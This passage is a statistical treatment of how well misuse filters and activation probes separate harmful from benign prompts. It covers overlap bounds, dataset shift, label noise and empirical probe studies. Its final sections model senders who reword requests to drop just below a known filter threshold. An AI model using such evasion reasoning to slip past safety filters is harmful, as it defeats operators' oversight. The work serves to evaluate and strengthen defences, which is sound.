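where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and benign test inputs. If a filter flags 168 of 200 harmful inputs and 32 of 200 benign ones, $J$ is 0.68 and the margin is 0.06. With about 95% confidence, TV is at least 0.62 and the overlap is at most 0.38.

Devroye and Gyorfi interpret TV as the share of one group's sample that you would have to change, on average, to turn it into a sample from the other group. Here, at least 62% of the benign scores would have to change before they looked like harmful ones.

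A classifier with the usual threshold of 50% can miss a real difference between two distributions. In an example by Näf and colleagues, two samples of 10,000 have nearly the same distribution, but 1% of the second comes from a separate cluster. At this threshold, the classifier assigned 4,879 points from the first sample and 4,850 from the second to the second sample, which is no evidence of a difference. At a threshold of 70%, the counts were 13 and 75, which would be very unlikely if the distributions were the same. A filter faces a similar problem when only a few of an attacker's messages are harmful.

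Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one would exaggerate the difference, so Näf and colleagues use a wider margin that allows for every threshold at once. In the example, their method gives a lower limit of 0.0022 on the true TV, which is at most 0.01, while the fixed threshold of 50% gives a lower limit of 0. They prove that, for large samples, their method can detect any difference that the best fixed threshold could have detected, even though the evaluator doesn't know which threshold that is.

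### Why a sample can't prove that the groups overlap

To show that no rule based on a score can be very accurate, an evaluator has to prove a lower bound on the overlap. This is impossible without assumptions about the densities.

To see why, compare two filters whose scores lie between 0 and 1:

- The first filter spreads the scores of both groups evenly over the whole range. The overlap is 1.
- For the second filter, we divide the range into 10 million tiny cells and pick half of them by lottery. Benign scores fall evenly over the chosen cells and harmful scores fall evenly over the others. The overlap is 0.

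An evaluator collects 200 scores from each group. With either filter, the chance that any two of the 400 scores share a cell is below 1%. If no two do, every such arrangement of scores is equally likely under both filters, so the evaluator cannot tell from the data which filter produced it.

If a procedure wrongly reports "the overlap is at least 0.1" at most 5% of the time, whatever the densities, then it can report this at most 5% of the time for the second filter, because the claim is false there. It can therefore report it at most about 6% of the time for the first filter. The procedure rarely confirms an overlap, even when the groups are identical. A larger sample doesn't help, because we can always make the cells smaller.

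At equal base rates, the Bayes error is 50% for the first of these two filters and 0 for the second, so any single estimate used for both is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

Devroye and Gyorfi published a theorem in 1990 showing that, for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution for which the TV distance between the estimate and the true distribution stays above 1/4 at every sample size. Their proof uses distributions that are not discrete and have no density. If the distribution has a density, a histogram eventually converges to it, as we saw earlier.

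*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that estimates of the Bayes error can converge arbitrarily slowly. For any estimation method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to 0, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's average error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. So no one can state in advance a sample size that is large enough for every distribution. The theorem holds even if the inputs are whole numbers.

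Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same one-sided pattern for several other properties of an unknown density. For example, a sample can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but it generally can't show that the density has at most three, since there could be more peaks too small to detect in the sample.

Most evaluators would be right to rule out a score that alternates between benign and harmful ten million times, but the problem is more realistic for whole texts. Almost every long text in a sample is unique, and a better classifier may find a distinction that all the tested ones miss. If a dozen filters all confuse two groups of texts, that is evidence that the groups are hard to tell apart, but the next filter may still distinguish them.

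### Assumptions that make a ceiling possible

An evaluator who cares only about single thresholds can get a guarantee in both directions, for any densities. Let $F(t)$ be the true share of a group's scores at or below $t$, and let $\hat F(t)$ be the share in a sample of $n$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is

$$P\left(\max_t |\hat F(t)-F(t)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

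With 200 scores, the right-hand side is 5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.096. An evaluator with 200 benign scores therefore knows the false-positive rate at every threshold to within about 0.10, with 95% confidence. 200 harmful scores give the same precision for the detection rate.

To cover both groups at once with 95% confidence, each band has to be slightly wider, at ±0.105, so $J$ is uncertain by up to 0.21. If the best $J$ in the sample is 0.68, then at that confidence level no threshold has a true $J$ above 0.89, and every threshold misclassifies at least 5.5% of inputs at equal base rates. With 2,000 scores per group and the same sample $J$, this lower bound rises to 12.7%. The true minimum error rate in the running example is 15.9%.

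This ceiling on accuracy holds only for rules with one threshold. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, one threshold is the best rule at equal base rates, so the same figures also give a lower bound on the overlap. More generally, the evaluator can assume that the densities cross at most a given number of times. Each extra band of flagged scores then widens the margin.

A filter with few possible scores doesn't need such an assumption, because nobody can divide its scores into smaller cells. If a filter reports whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the evaluator has 10,000 scores from each group, chance lowers the estimated overlap by at most about 0.06 on average.

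The evaluator can also assume that the densities are smooth. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* explains that there is usually no useful confidence band for an arbitrary curve, and suggests assuming a limit on how rough the curve is as one remedy. The evaluator can't fully check this assumption against the data, so it needs some other justification. Estimates that use annotators' uncertainty about each label don't require densities, but they depend on annotators judging that uncertainty correctly.

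### Confidence intervals

Most published confidence intervals for the overlap assume normal scores. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues describe a recent method that also allows the scores to depend on other facts, such as a patient's age. For a filter, the equivalent might be the length of a text. Without such extra facts, their method works like this:

1. Calculate the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of each group's $n$ scores.
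2. For each group, draw a random value from the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, divide $(n-1)s^2$ by it, and use the result as a plausible true variance.
3. Draw a standard normal value, multiply it by the square root of that variance divided by $n$, and subtract the result from $m$ to get a plausible true mean.
4. Put the plausible means and variances of both groups into the formula for the overlap of two normal curves.
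5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the running example with 200 scores per group, the interval would typically run from about 0.26 to 0.38. It has a lower end only because assuming that the scores are normally distributed rules out curves like those of the filter with 10 million cells.

Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues warn that the method can give false results if the scores are far from normal. They suggest first applying a Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to make both groups as close to normal as possible. This can correct a long tail on one side, but it wouldn't remove the two separate peaks in the harmful scores from the example with plainly worded and coded requests.

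Their simulations compare the method with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original one and recalculates the overlap each time. The bootstrap also works with estimators that don't assume normal curves, but it can make their bias worse. In the example with identical groups and 50 bins, the true overlap is 1, but the first estimate is 0.72. Resampling adds more noise, so the new estimates centre on about 0.6, and a simple 95% interval based on them would lie far below 1.

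### How much data the tails need

Checking that a filter meets a strict limit on false positives takes much more data than estimating the overlap. Suppose a filter flags none of 3,000 benign test inputs. If its true false-positive rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

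If $n$ benign inputs produce no false positives, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 benign inputs with no false positives. When one input in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold with the fewest mistakes in the running example has a false-positive rate of about 0.0004%. Confirming that would take about 700,000 benign inputs with no false positives.

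A few false positives raise the upper limit considerably. If the filter flags 3 of the 3,000 inputs, the measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, but the upper limit is 0.26%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a filter that catches every harmful input would have a precision of 50% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 28% with a rate of 0.26%.

Fitting a curve to the benign scores and reading off its tail is easy, but the result depends on the curve's assumed shape where the sample has no data. Suppose one benign input in 500 is about vaccine research and scores like a harmful input in the running example. A sample of 200 benign inputs has a 67% chance of containing no such inputs. These inputs change the overlap by at most 0.002, but they more than quadruple the false-positive rate at the threshold of 4.45.

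## How the choice of inputs and labels changes the overlap

More data makes an overlap estimate more precise, but only for inputs like those in the test set. The benign density $f_0$ and the harmful density $f_1$ depend on which benign and harmful inputs the evaluator collected, and on who decided what counted as harmful. Changing the inputs or the labels can move the same filter's overlap from nearly 0 to more than a half.

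### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested activation probes on harmful and harmless requests that share a topic. These are harder to tell apart than a request for bomb instructions and a request for a recipe.

For each of five language models, Schwarz built a probe from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. The probe scores a request by how far its activations lie along the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

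The broad test used 320 harmful requests and 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The matched test used 70 pairs of requests that a language model drafted and Schwarz reviewed and labelled. The two requests in a pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one asks for something harmful. Schwarz withheld the texts but illustrated the contrast with the examples of adapting malware for an attack and analysing it during an authorized investigation.

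| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Matched harmless requests blocked | Error after refitting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 98.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 81.4% | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 97.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 68.6% | 22.9% |

On the broad test, these AUROCs mean the overlap is at most 0.09. The same probes and thresholds had blocked at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, but they blocked most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. They still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests.

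The last column shows the balanced error when Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the others. Twice this error is an approximate upper limit on the overlap, and ranges from 0.46 to 0.66 across the models. For the Llama probe, the AUROC also implies an overlap of at least 0.60 if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Most of the Llama probe's loss therefore seems to come from the score rather than the threshold.

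The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. But some topics score higher than others, so a single threshold for all topics can't make use of the difference within pairs.

Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the original 200 requests. These blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz reserves the term "Entanglement Wall" for probes that meet several criteria, including a refitted error above 20% with 95% confidence. Three of the five probes met all of them. The results for the two Qwen probes were mixed, partly because their refitted error could have been as low as 17%.

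The overlap limits classifiers that use these scores, not those that use the activations behind them. Schwarz trained classifiers on activations from three models, using some of the matched pairs, and they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest. However, a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 after the same training, so the pairs may contain wording that reveals the label and that real requests lack.

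### Schwarz's "central overlap"

Schwarz also reports a "central overlap" of 0.26 to 0.54 for the matched pairs, which is a different measure from the Weitzman overlap. To calculate it, Schwarz takes the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each group's scores and divides the length the two ranges share by the total length they cover.

In the running example, the benign range is −1.28 to 1.28 and the harmful range is 0.72 to 3.28. The ranges together span 4.56 and share 0.56, so the central overlap is 0.12, while the Weitzman overlap is 0.317. If the two means were 2.56 standard deviations apart, the ranges would just touch and the central overlap would be 0, but the Weitzman overlap would still be 0.20.

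Like Morisita's measure, the central overlap depends on the scale of the scores. Converting the running example's scores to probabilities with the logistic function raises the central overlap from 0.12 to 0.15.

### Benign prompts near the policy boundary

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, kept the score fixed and changed the benign prompts. Their method estimates how uncertain a model is about the next token at each point in a prompt, based on a middle layer's activations. For Llama, the score is the share of steps at which this uncertainty falls. Here is how well it separated one set of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT, from three sets of benign ones:

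| Benign prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Benign part of WildJailbreak | 0.936 |
| UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations | 0.790 |
| Benign part of JailbreakBench, written to resemble harmful requests | 0.090 |

Llama's average AUROC over three harmful sets fell from 0.941 with the first two benign sets to 0.348 with the third. A Qwen model had almost the same result.

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups, but this explanation doesn't fit the last row. An AUROC of 0.090 means the overlap is at most 0.42, so the score separates those groups fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order.

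They also argue that the result needn't mean more false positives in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but less reassuring for a service used by security engineers or biologists, whose routine prompts are often close to the boundary.

*TERM* (2026) found a similar effect when it kept the same harmful prompts but replaced GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with harmless instructions. The AUROC was then close to 0.5 in many layers of the Llama and Qwen models.

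Training on difficult benign prompts may help only with prompts of the same kind. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained two prompt-injection detectors with up to 419 extra benign prompts that contained security-related language. The retraining helped on prompts from the same curated collection but not on 872 difficult benign prompts from other sources, no matter how many of the extra prompts it included.

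### Cues that reveal the dataset

Evaluators often take harmful inputs from one dataset and benign inputs from another. A classifier can then do well by recognizing the dataset.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. Accuracy fell sharply when they tested the probes on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified only 0.4% of these prompts as harmful.

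To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets.

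Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on 18 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from a model's activations 96.6% of the time.

A probe for attacks had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training data included other examples from the test datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset completely. The first value means the overlap is at most 0.09. The second means it is at least 0.18, if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts also showed a gap, so clues from single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation.

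### How far a shift can move the overlap

The total variation distance gives a limit on what distribution shift can do. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the benign and harmful densities in use. Let $\delta_0$ be the total variation distance between $f_0$ and $g_0$, and $\delta_1$ the distance between $f_1$ and $g_1$. At every score,

$$|g_1-g_0| \le |g_1-f_1| + |f_1-f_0| + |f_0-g_0|$$

because going from $g_1$ to $g_0$ by way of the other two values can't be shorter than going directly. Integrating both sides and halving them gives

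$$\text{TV}(g_0,g_1) \le \text{TV}(f_0,f_1)+\delta_0+\delta_1$$

The same argument with $f$ and $g$ swapped gives the opposite limit. Since the overlap is $1-\text{TV}$,

$$|\text{OVL}_{\text{use}}-\text{OVL}_{\text{test}}| \le \delta_0+\delta_1$$

Suppose a filter has a measured overlap of 0.05 and each group shifts by up to 0.2. The overlap in use could then be anything from 0 to 0.45. To see that 0.45 is possible, take a filter that reports only "low" or "high":

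| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs in the test | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful inputs in the test | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Benign inputs in use | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Harmful inputs in use | 22.5% | 77.5% |

Each group has shifted by 0.2, and the overlap has risen from $0.025+0.025$ to $0.225+0.225$.

If 20% of the benign inputs in use are of a kind that the test left out, and the rest are like those in the test, the benign shift is at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 only if the new inputs never share a score with the old ones. Schwarz's two benign sets share almost no scores. The Llama probe's threshold flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts and 69 of the 70 matched harmless requests, so the shift between the two sets is about 0.99. With a shift that large, the inequality allows any value of the overlap.

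If only a tenth of an operator's benign traffic resembles the matched requests and the rest resembles XSTest, the overlap can rise by at most 0.1. But the false-positive rate at Schwarz's threshold rises from about 0 to about 10%, which would give the filter very low precision if harm is rare.

To check whether the scores of benign inputs have shifted, an operator can compare all recent scores with the benign test scores, without labelling the recent inputs. This works because harmful inputs are rare. If they make up one input in 1,000, the distance between the score distributions of all traffic and benign traffic is at most 0.001. The same comparison doesn't work for harmful inputs, because the traffic contains too few of them to show how their scores have changed.

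### Wrong labels

Someone can also collect the right inputs and label them wrongly. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs labelled benign are really harmful, that the same share of those labelled harmful are really benign, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. The measured densities are then

$$(1-\varepsilon)f_0+\varepsilon f_1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\varepsilon)f_1+\varepsilon f_0$$

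If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples labeled as each class belongs to the other class, the difference between the measured score densities is $(1-2\varepsilon)(f_1-f_0)$, so the measured total variation distance (TV) is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the true one. The overlap is $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so with 5% wrong labels, the overlap in the running example would appear to be 0.386 instead of 0.317. A score that separates the classes perfectly would appear to have an overlap of 0.10.

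Labelling mistakes that depend on the score can instead lower the measured overlap. In the extreme case, the evaluator uses the filter's own decisions as labels. Every input labelled harmful then scores above the threshold and every input labelled benign scores below it, so the measured overlap is 0 however bad the filter is. Labels from a model similar to the filter could cause a milder version of this.

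Schwarz checked for wrong labels by having GPT-5.6 Sol classify all 900 requests from four collections of matched pairs. Its labels agreed with the manual labels 94.2% of the time. Removing the pairs where the labels differed changed no matched AUROC by more than 0.024. The check is limited because no second person reviewed the labels and the model rated only 72% of pairs as similar in form.

### Estimating the Bayes error from disagreement

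Reviewers sometimes fully understand an input and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would call input $x$ harmful, and suppose we judge a filter against that reviewer's label. If 30% of reviewers would call an input harmful, the filter minimizes its error by labeling the input benign, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate on an input $x$ is the smaller of $p(x)$ and $1-p(x)$.

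Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, use this to estimate the Bayes error without training a classifier or even looking at the inputs. They average the smaller share over $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{p_i,\,1-p_i\}$$

If the shares are exact, 1,000 inputs are enough to get within about 2 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

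The average is an estimate of the earlier formula for the Bayes error, applied to whole inputs. By Bayes' rule, $p(x)$ is the part of $x$'s frequency that comes from harmful labels, $\pi_1P_1(x)$, divided by its total frequency. The overlap of the inputs is therefore the average of

$$\min\left\{\frac{p_i}{\pi_1},\,\frac{1-p_i}{\pi_0}\right\}$$

Suppose reviewers would call four equally common inputs harmful 0%, 10%, 40% and 100% of the time. The Bayes error is $(0+0.1+0.4+0)/4$, or 12.5%. The base rate is 37.5%, and the second formula gives an overlap of 0.31.

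In practice, the evaluator has only a few reviewers per input and has to use the share of them who said "harmful". With one reviewer, that share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is 0 whatever the truth. More reviewers reduce this bias, but slowly for the most disputed inputs:

| Reviewers per input | Average estimate if the true value is 0.1 | Average estimate if the true value is 0.5 |
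|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the estimate is never too high on average if each reviewer's answer is an independent draw from the true probability. With $m$ reviewers, the average shortfall for an input is at most

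$$\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\;\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

where $\pi$ is the usual 3.14. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 0.557. The new theory, together with the 0.05% error rate of an existing classifier, lowers that limit to 0.003.

The estimate can instead be too high when reviewers see less than the people who set the official labels. In that image set, people labelled pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the official labels were based on the full-size versions. The estimated minimum error was higher than the error rate a real model had already achieved. A misuse filter could have the same problem if the reviewers saw only one message and the official label came from someone who had read the whole conversation.

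An evaluator might use a model's confidence in place of the reviewers' shares. Ushio and colleagues show that this can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If half of all inputs are harmful, a model that always answers "50%" is calibrated, but the Bayes error estimated from its answers would be 50% even for groups that are easy to separate.

The Bayes error also depends on how a correct answer is defined. If a policy counts an input as harmful whenever most of a very large panel would say so, each input has a definite label (ties aside). The Bayes error for whole inputs is then 0, however much the panel's members disagree.

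### Evidence from hate speech and emotion labels

HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels got 80% of the unanimous test posts right and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the share of votes each label received didn't help, and modelling each annotator separately slightly lowered accuracy on the disputed posts.

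The 58% is less bad than it looks. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority says "hateful" 60% of the time. A classifier that always gave the more popular answer would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of such posts.

The annotators also highlighted the words they had based their answers on. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or just offensive, both people had highlighted substantially the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that annotators have different thresholds for calling a post hateful, rather than that they misread posts. They accept that three annotators are too few to distinguish these explanations with certainty, since the one who disagrees may have made a mistake.

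For 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, all three annotators chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". If a filter is meant to block both, the annotators agree that those posts should be blocked, and the number of disputed posts falls to 545. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from the policy's distinction between the two labels.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much of a classifier's error comes from disagreement among annotators. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the classifier disagreed with a random annotator 38.8% of the time. The estimated minimum error was 25.8% without correcting for the small number of annotators and 39.1% with the strongest correction.

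Inoshita also tried to remove careless answers by assuming that each annotator sometimes ignores the text and picks a label at random. Depending on the method, between 38% and 103% of the classifier's error then appeared to be unavoidable. A figure above 100% can't be right, because no classifier can have less error than the unavoidable minimum. After further checks, Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

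The same analysis, applied to a dataset of offensive posts, gave a most cautious estimate of 13.7% for the minimum error, compared with an existing classifier's error of 33.2%. Even with five annotators per post, estimates of the share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 41% to 64%. An evaluator who reports one such figure without its method could make the same filter look either nearly perfect or far from perfect.

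### Harmful requests and harmful outcomes

A label may describe what a user asked for or what the model did in response, and reviewers can agree on every label even if they are using the wrong definition. If labels describe the response, an attack that the model refuses counts as benign, so many requests move from $f_1$ to $f_0$.

Changing the inputs or labels can reverse a score's ranking, as happened with the harmful-intent score that Luo and colleagues tested. The reversal also occurred without jailbreak wrappers. Among 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the few that drew a harmful reply tended to score lower than the rest (AUROC 0.128). Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, was no better than guessing at predicting which wrapped attacks would succeed (AUROC 0.507).

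The model's internal activity did contain information about the outcome. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal features with outcome labels, its AUROC for the wrapped requests was 0.930. An operator can train on request labels to find malicious users, but also needs outcome labels to prevent harmful replies.

Those outcome labels apply to a particular model. The same 100 wrapped requests drew 27 harmful replies from the Llama model, 70 from a Mistral model and 10 from a Qwen model. Luo and colleagues computed the score from each model's activity and compared it with the outcomes from all three models. The ranking was clearly reversed in six of the nine combinations and clearly correct in none.

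Outcome labels can also make harmful examples scarce. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests classifiers on prompts with and without the model's response, and only 3.7% of its prompt–response pairs are harmful.

The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because few attacks succeeded and other models judged the replies. Of Llama's 27 replies labeled harmful, a second judge labeled only 14 as harmful. The score's AUROC for predicting success was still 0.220 with that judge's labels.

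## Inputs written to look benign

The overlap is computed from a fixed harmful density $f_1$, but someone whose request the filter blocks can reword it and try again, so the scores of harmful inputs come to depend on what the filter flags. An evaluator can correct an ordinary distribution shift by collecting better inputs. This shift can happen again after every correction, because people can reword their requests in response to the updated filter.

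Suppose harmful senders in the running example can lower each score by 1 without making the request less useful to them. The harmful mean falls from 2 to 1, and the overlap rises from 0.317 to $2\,\Phi(-0.5) = 0.617$. The old threshold of 1 now misses half of harmful inputs instead of 15.9%, and still flags 15.9% of benign ones. At equal base rates, moving the threshold to 0.5, where the curves now cross, lowers the error rate only from 32.9% to 30.9%.

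A sender who knows that the threshold is 1 can leave inputs that score below 1 unchanged and lower those that score between 1 and 2 to just under 1. The filter again misses half of harmful inputs, but 34% of all harmful inputs now score just below the threshold. The overlap measured on these inputs would be about 0.18, which is lower than before anyone adapted. A filter could exploit this by also flagging the narrow band just below 1, but only until senders aimed for a different score. Measuring the overlap again on adapted inputs therefore doesn't show how well a filter can perform over time.

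### The best guarantee against a set of disguises

We can treat the problem as a game. The operator chooses a rule, and the sender, who knows the rule, chooses a harmful distribution $g$ from the set $G$ of all those the sender can produce. Benign users don't react. If the rule flags the scores in $A$, then for every $g$ in $G$

$$g(A)-P_0(A) \le \text{TV}(f_0,g)$$

The sender can always choose the $g$ closest to the benign density, so no rule can guarantee a Youden's $J$ above the smallest TV in the set. Under certain conditions, some rule does guarantee that much:

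$$\max_{\text{rules}}\;\min_{g\in G} J = \min_{g\in G}\text{TV}(f_0,g)$$

This is a minimax result. According to *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026), Kraft published a version in 1955 and credited it to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf prove the result for a convex and compact set, and they also let the benign distribution vary.

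In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 flags 30.9% of benign inputs. A harmful input can go unflagged only if its original score was below 1.5, and 30.9% of harmful inputs meet that condition, so $J$ is at least 0.383 however the senders behave. If they lower every score by exactly 1, TV is also 0.383, so no rule can guarantee a higher $J$.

The set of score distributions a sender can produce is convex if the sender can also produce any mixture of two distributions in the set. Suppose half of benign inputs score 1 and half score 2. One disguise gives every harmful input a score of 1, and another gives every harmful input a score of 2. Each has a TV distance of 0.5 from the benign distribution, but a sender who tosses a coin to choose between them for each input produces exactly the benign distribution. The operator therefore can't guarantee any separation between harmful and benign inputs,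 even though someone who knew which disguise was in use could detect either one.

Compactness means, roughly, that the set includes its own limits. Larsson and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. In a filter version of their example, benign scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a harmful sender picks one exact score. TV is 1 whichever score the sender picks, because a benign input almost never gets that score. But an operator who sees only one input and doesn't know which score to look for can't do better than guessing.

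Flagging at random can help against a sender who adapts, although it never helps when the distributions are fixed. Suppose a filter's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the operator knows only that the benign mean is at most 0.2 and the harmful mean is at least 0.7. No single threshold guarantees a $J$ above about 0.01, because a large share of benign inputs could score just above it and a large share of harmful inputs just below it. Flagging each input with a probability equal to its score guarantees a $J$ of 0.5, and an example in Larsson and colleagues' paper implies that no rule can do better.

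### Huber's least favourable distributions

In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber solved the game for sets of distributions close to a known one. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) sets out the results. In one of Huber's models, a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs can come from any distribution. The least favourable distributions are the pair that is hardest to tell apart. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes them as being "as similar as possible".

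If only harmful senders adapt, the least favourable harmful density is

$$g^* = \max\{(1-\varepsilon)f_1,\; c f_0\}$$

with $c$ chosen so that the total area is 1. The senders place their disguised inputs at low scores, where they copy the shape of the benign density. If they can disguise a random fifth of their inputs in the running example, $c$ is 0.36, the copying covers all scores below about 0.61, and the best guaranteed $J$ is 0.52.

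The likelihood ratio $g^*/f_0$ never falls below $c$, which limits how much one low-scoring input can offset the others when an operator combines several inputs from one account. With the ordinary ratio, a score of $s$ adds $2s-2$ to the logarithm of the combined ratio, so one input scoring −10 would cancel out eleven scoring 2. With the floor, no input can subtract more than about 1.0, while a score of 2 adds about 1.8. Huber proved that $f_0$ and $g^*$ remain the hardest pair to tell apart for any number of independent inputs.

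In Huber's other model, the senders can choose which inputs to replace. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the least favourable pair when both groups can change in this way. The densities stay as they were where the likelihood ratio is moderate, and become combinations of $f_0$ and $f_1$ where it is extreme. Vallinayagam and colleagues add a third model, in which senders can't rewrite anything but can hold back the inputs most likely to get caught. Here is what each kind of freedom does to the running example when only harmful senders have it:

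| What harmful senders can do | Best guaranteed $J$ | Overlap under the worst disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| Hold back any fifth of their inputs | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Replace a random fifth with anything | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Replace any fifth they choose | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| Lower every score by up to 1 | 0.383 | 0.617 |

The operator has to guess $\varepsilon$, and guessing slightly too low can make the test useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct two distributions for which a test designed for one value of $\varepsilon$ fails when the true value is only a little higher. As inputs accumulate, the sum of the test's two error rates approaches 1, which is no better than flagging at random. They chose these distributions to produce the failure, so the result doesn't show how common it is. If the guess is too high, the number of inputs needed for a reliable verdict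 may increase sharply.

### Adversarial Bayes error

Huber's two models allow some inputs to change completely. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, usually assumes instead that every input can move, but only by a limited distance. The adversarial Bayes error is the lowest error rate any filter can reach under that assumption.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) connected this error to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. The connection comes from pairing each benign input with a harmful one. If harmful senders can lower their scores by up to $r$, they can make the two inputs in a pair look the same whenever the harmful score is at most $r$ above the benign one. The best guaranteed $J$ is the smallest share of pairs, over all possible pairings,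 in which the harmful score is more than $r$ above the benign one.

For example, suppose four benign inputs score 0, 1, 2 and 3, four harmful ones score 2, 4, 5 and 9, and $r$ is 2. We can pair the harmful 2 with the benign 1, the 4 with the 2, and the 5 with the 3. The 9 is more than 2 away from every benign score, so the best guaranteed $J$ is 1/4. A threshold of 7 achieves this by catching only the input that started at 9. If $r$ is 0, only the two inputs that score 2 match, and the same method gives 3/4, the ordinary total variation distance.

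Most published results let both groups move by up to $\varepsilon$, so two inputs can meet if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Dohmatob (2020), in *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, proved a lower bound on the error for a wide range of attacks. For attacks limited by distance, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved an exact formula at equal base rates. The error is half the largest share of pairs that can meet. For two bell curves with means $d$ apart and standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

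$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d/2-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than $d/2$. In the running example, with both groups moving by 0.5, the error is 30.9%, the same as when harmful senders alone move by 1.

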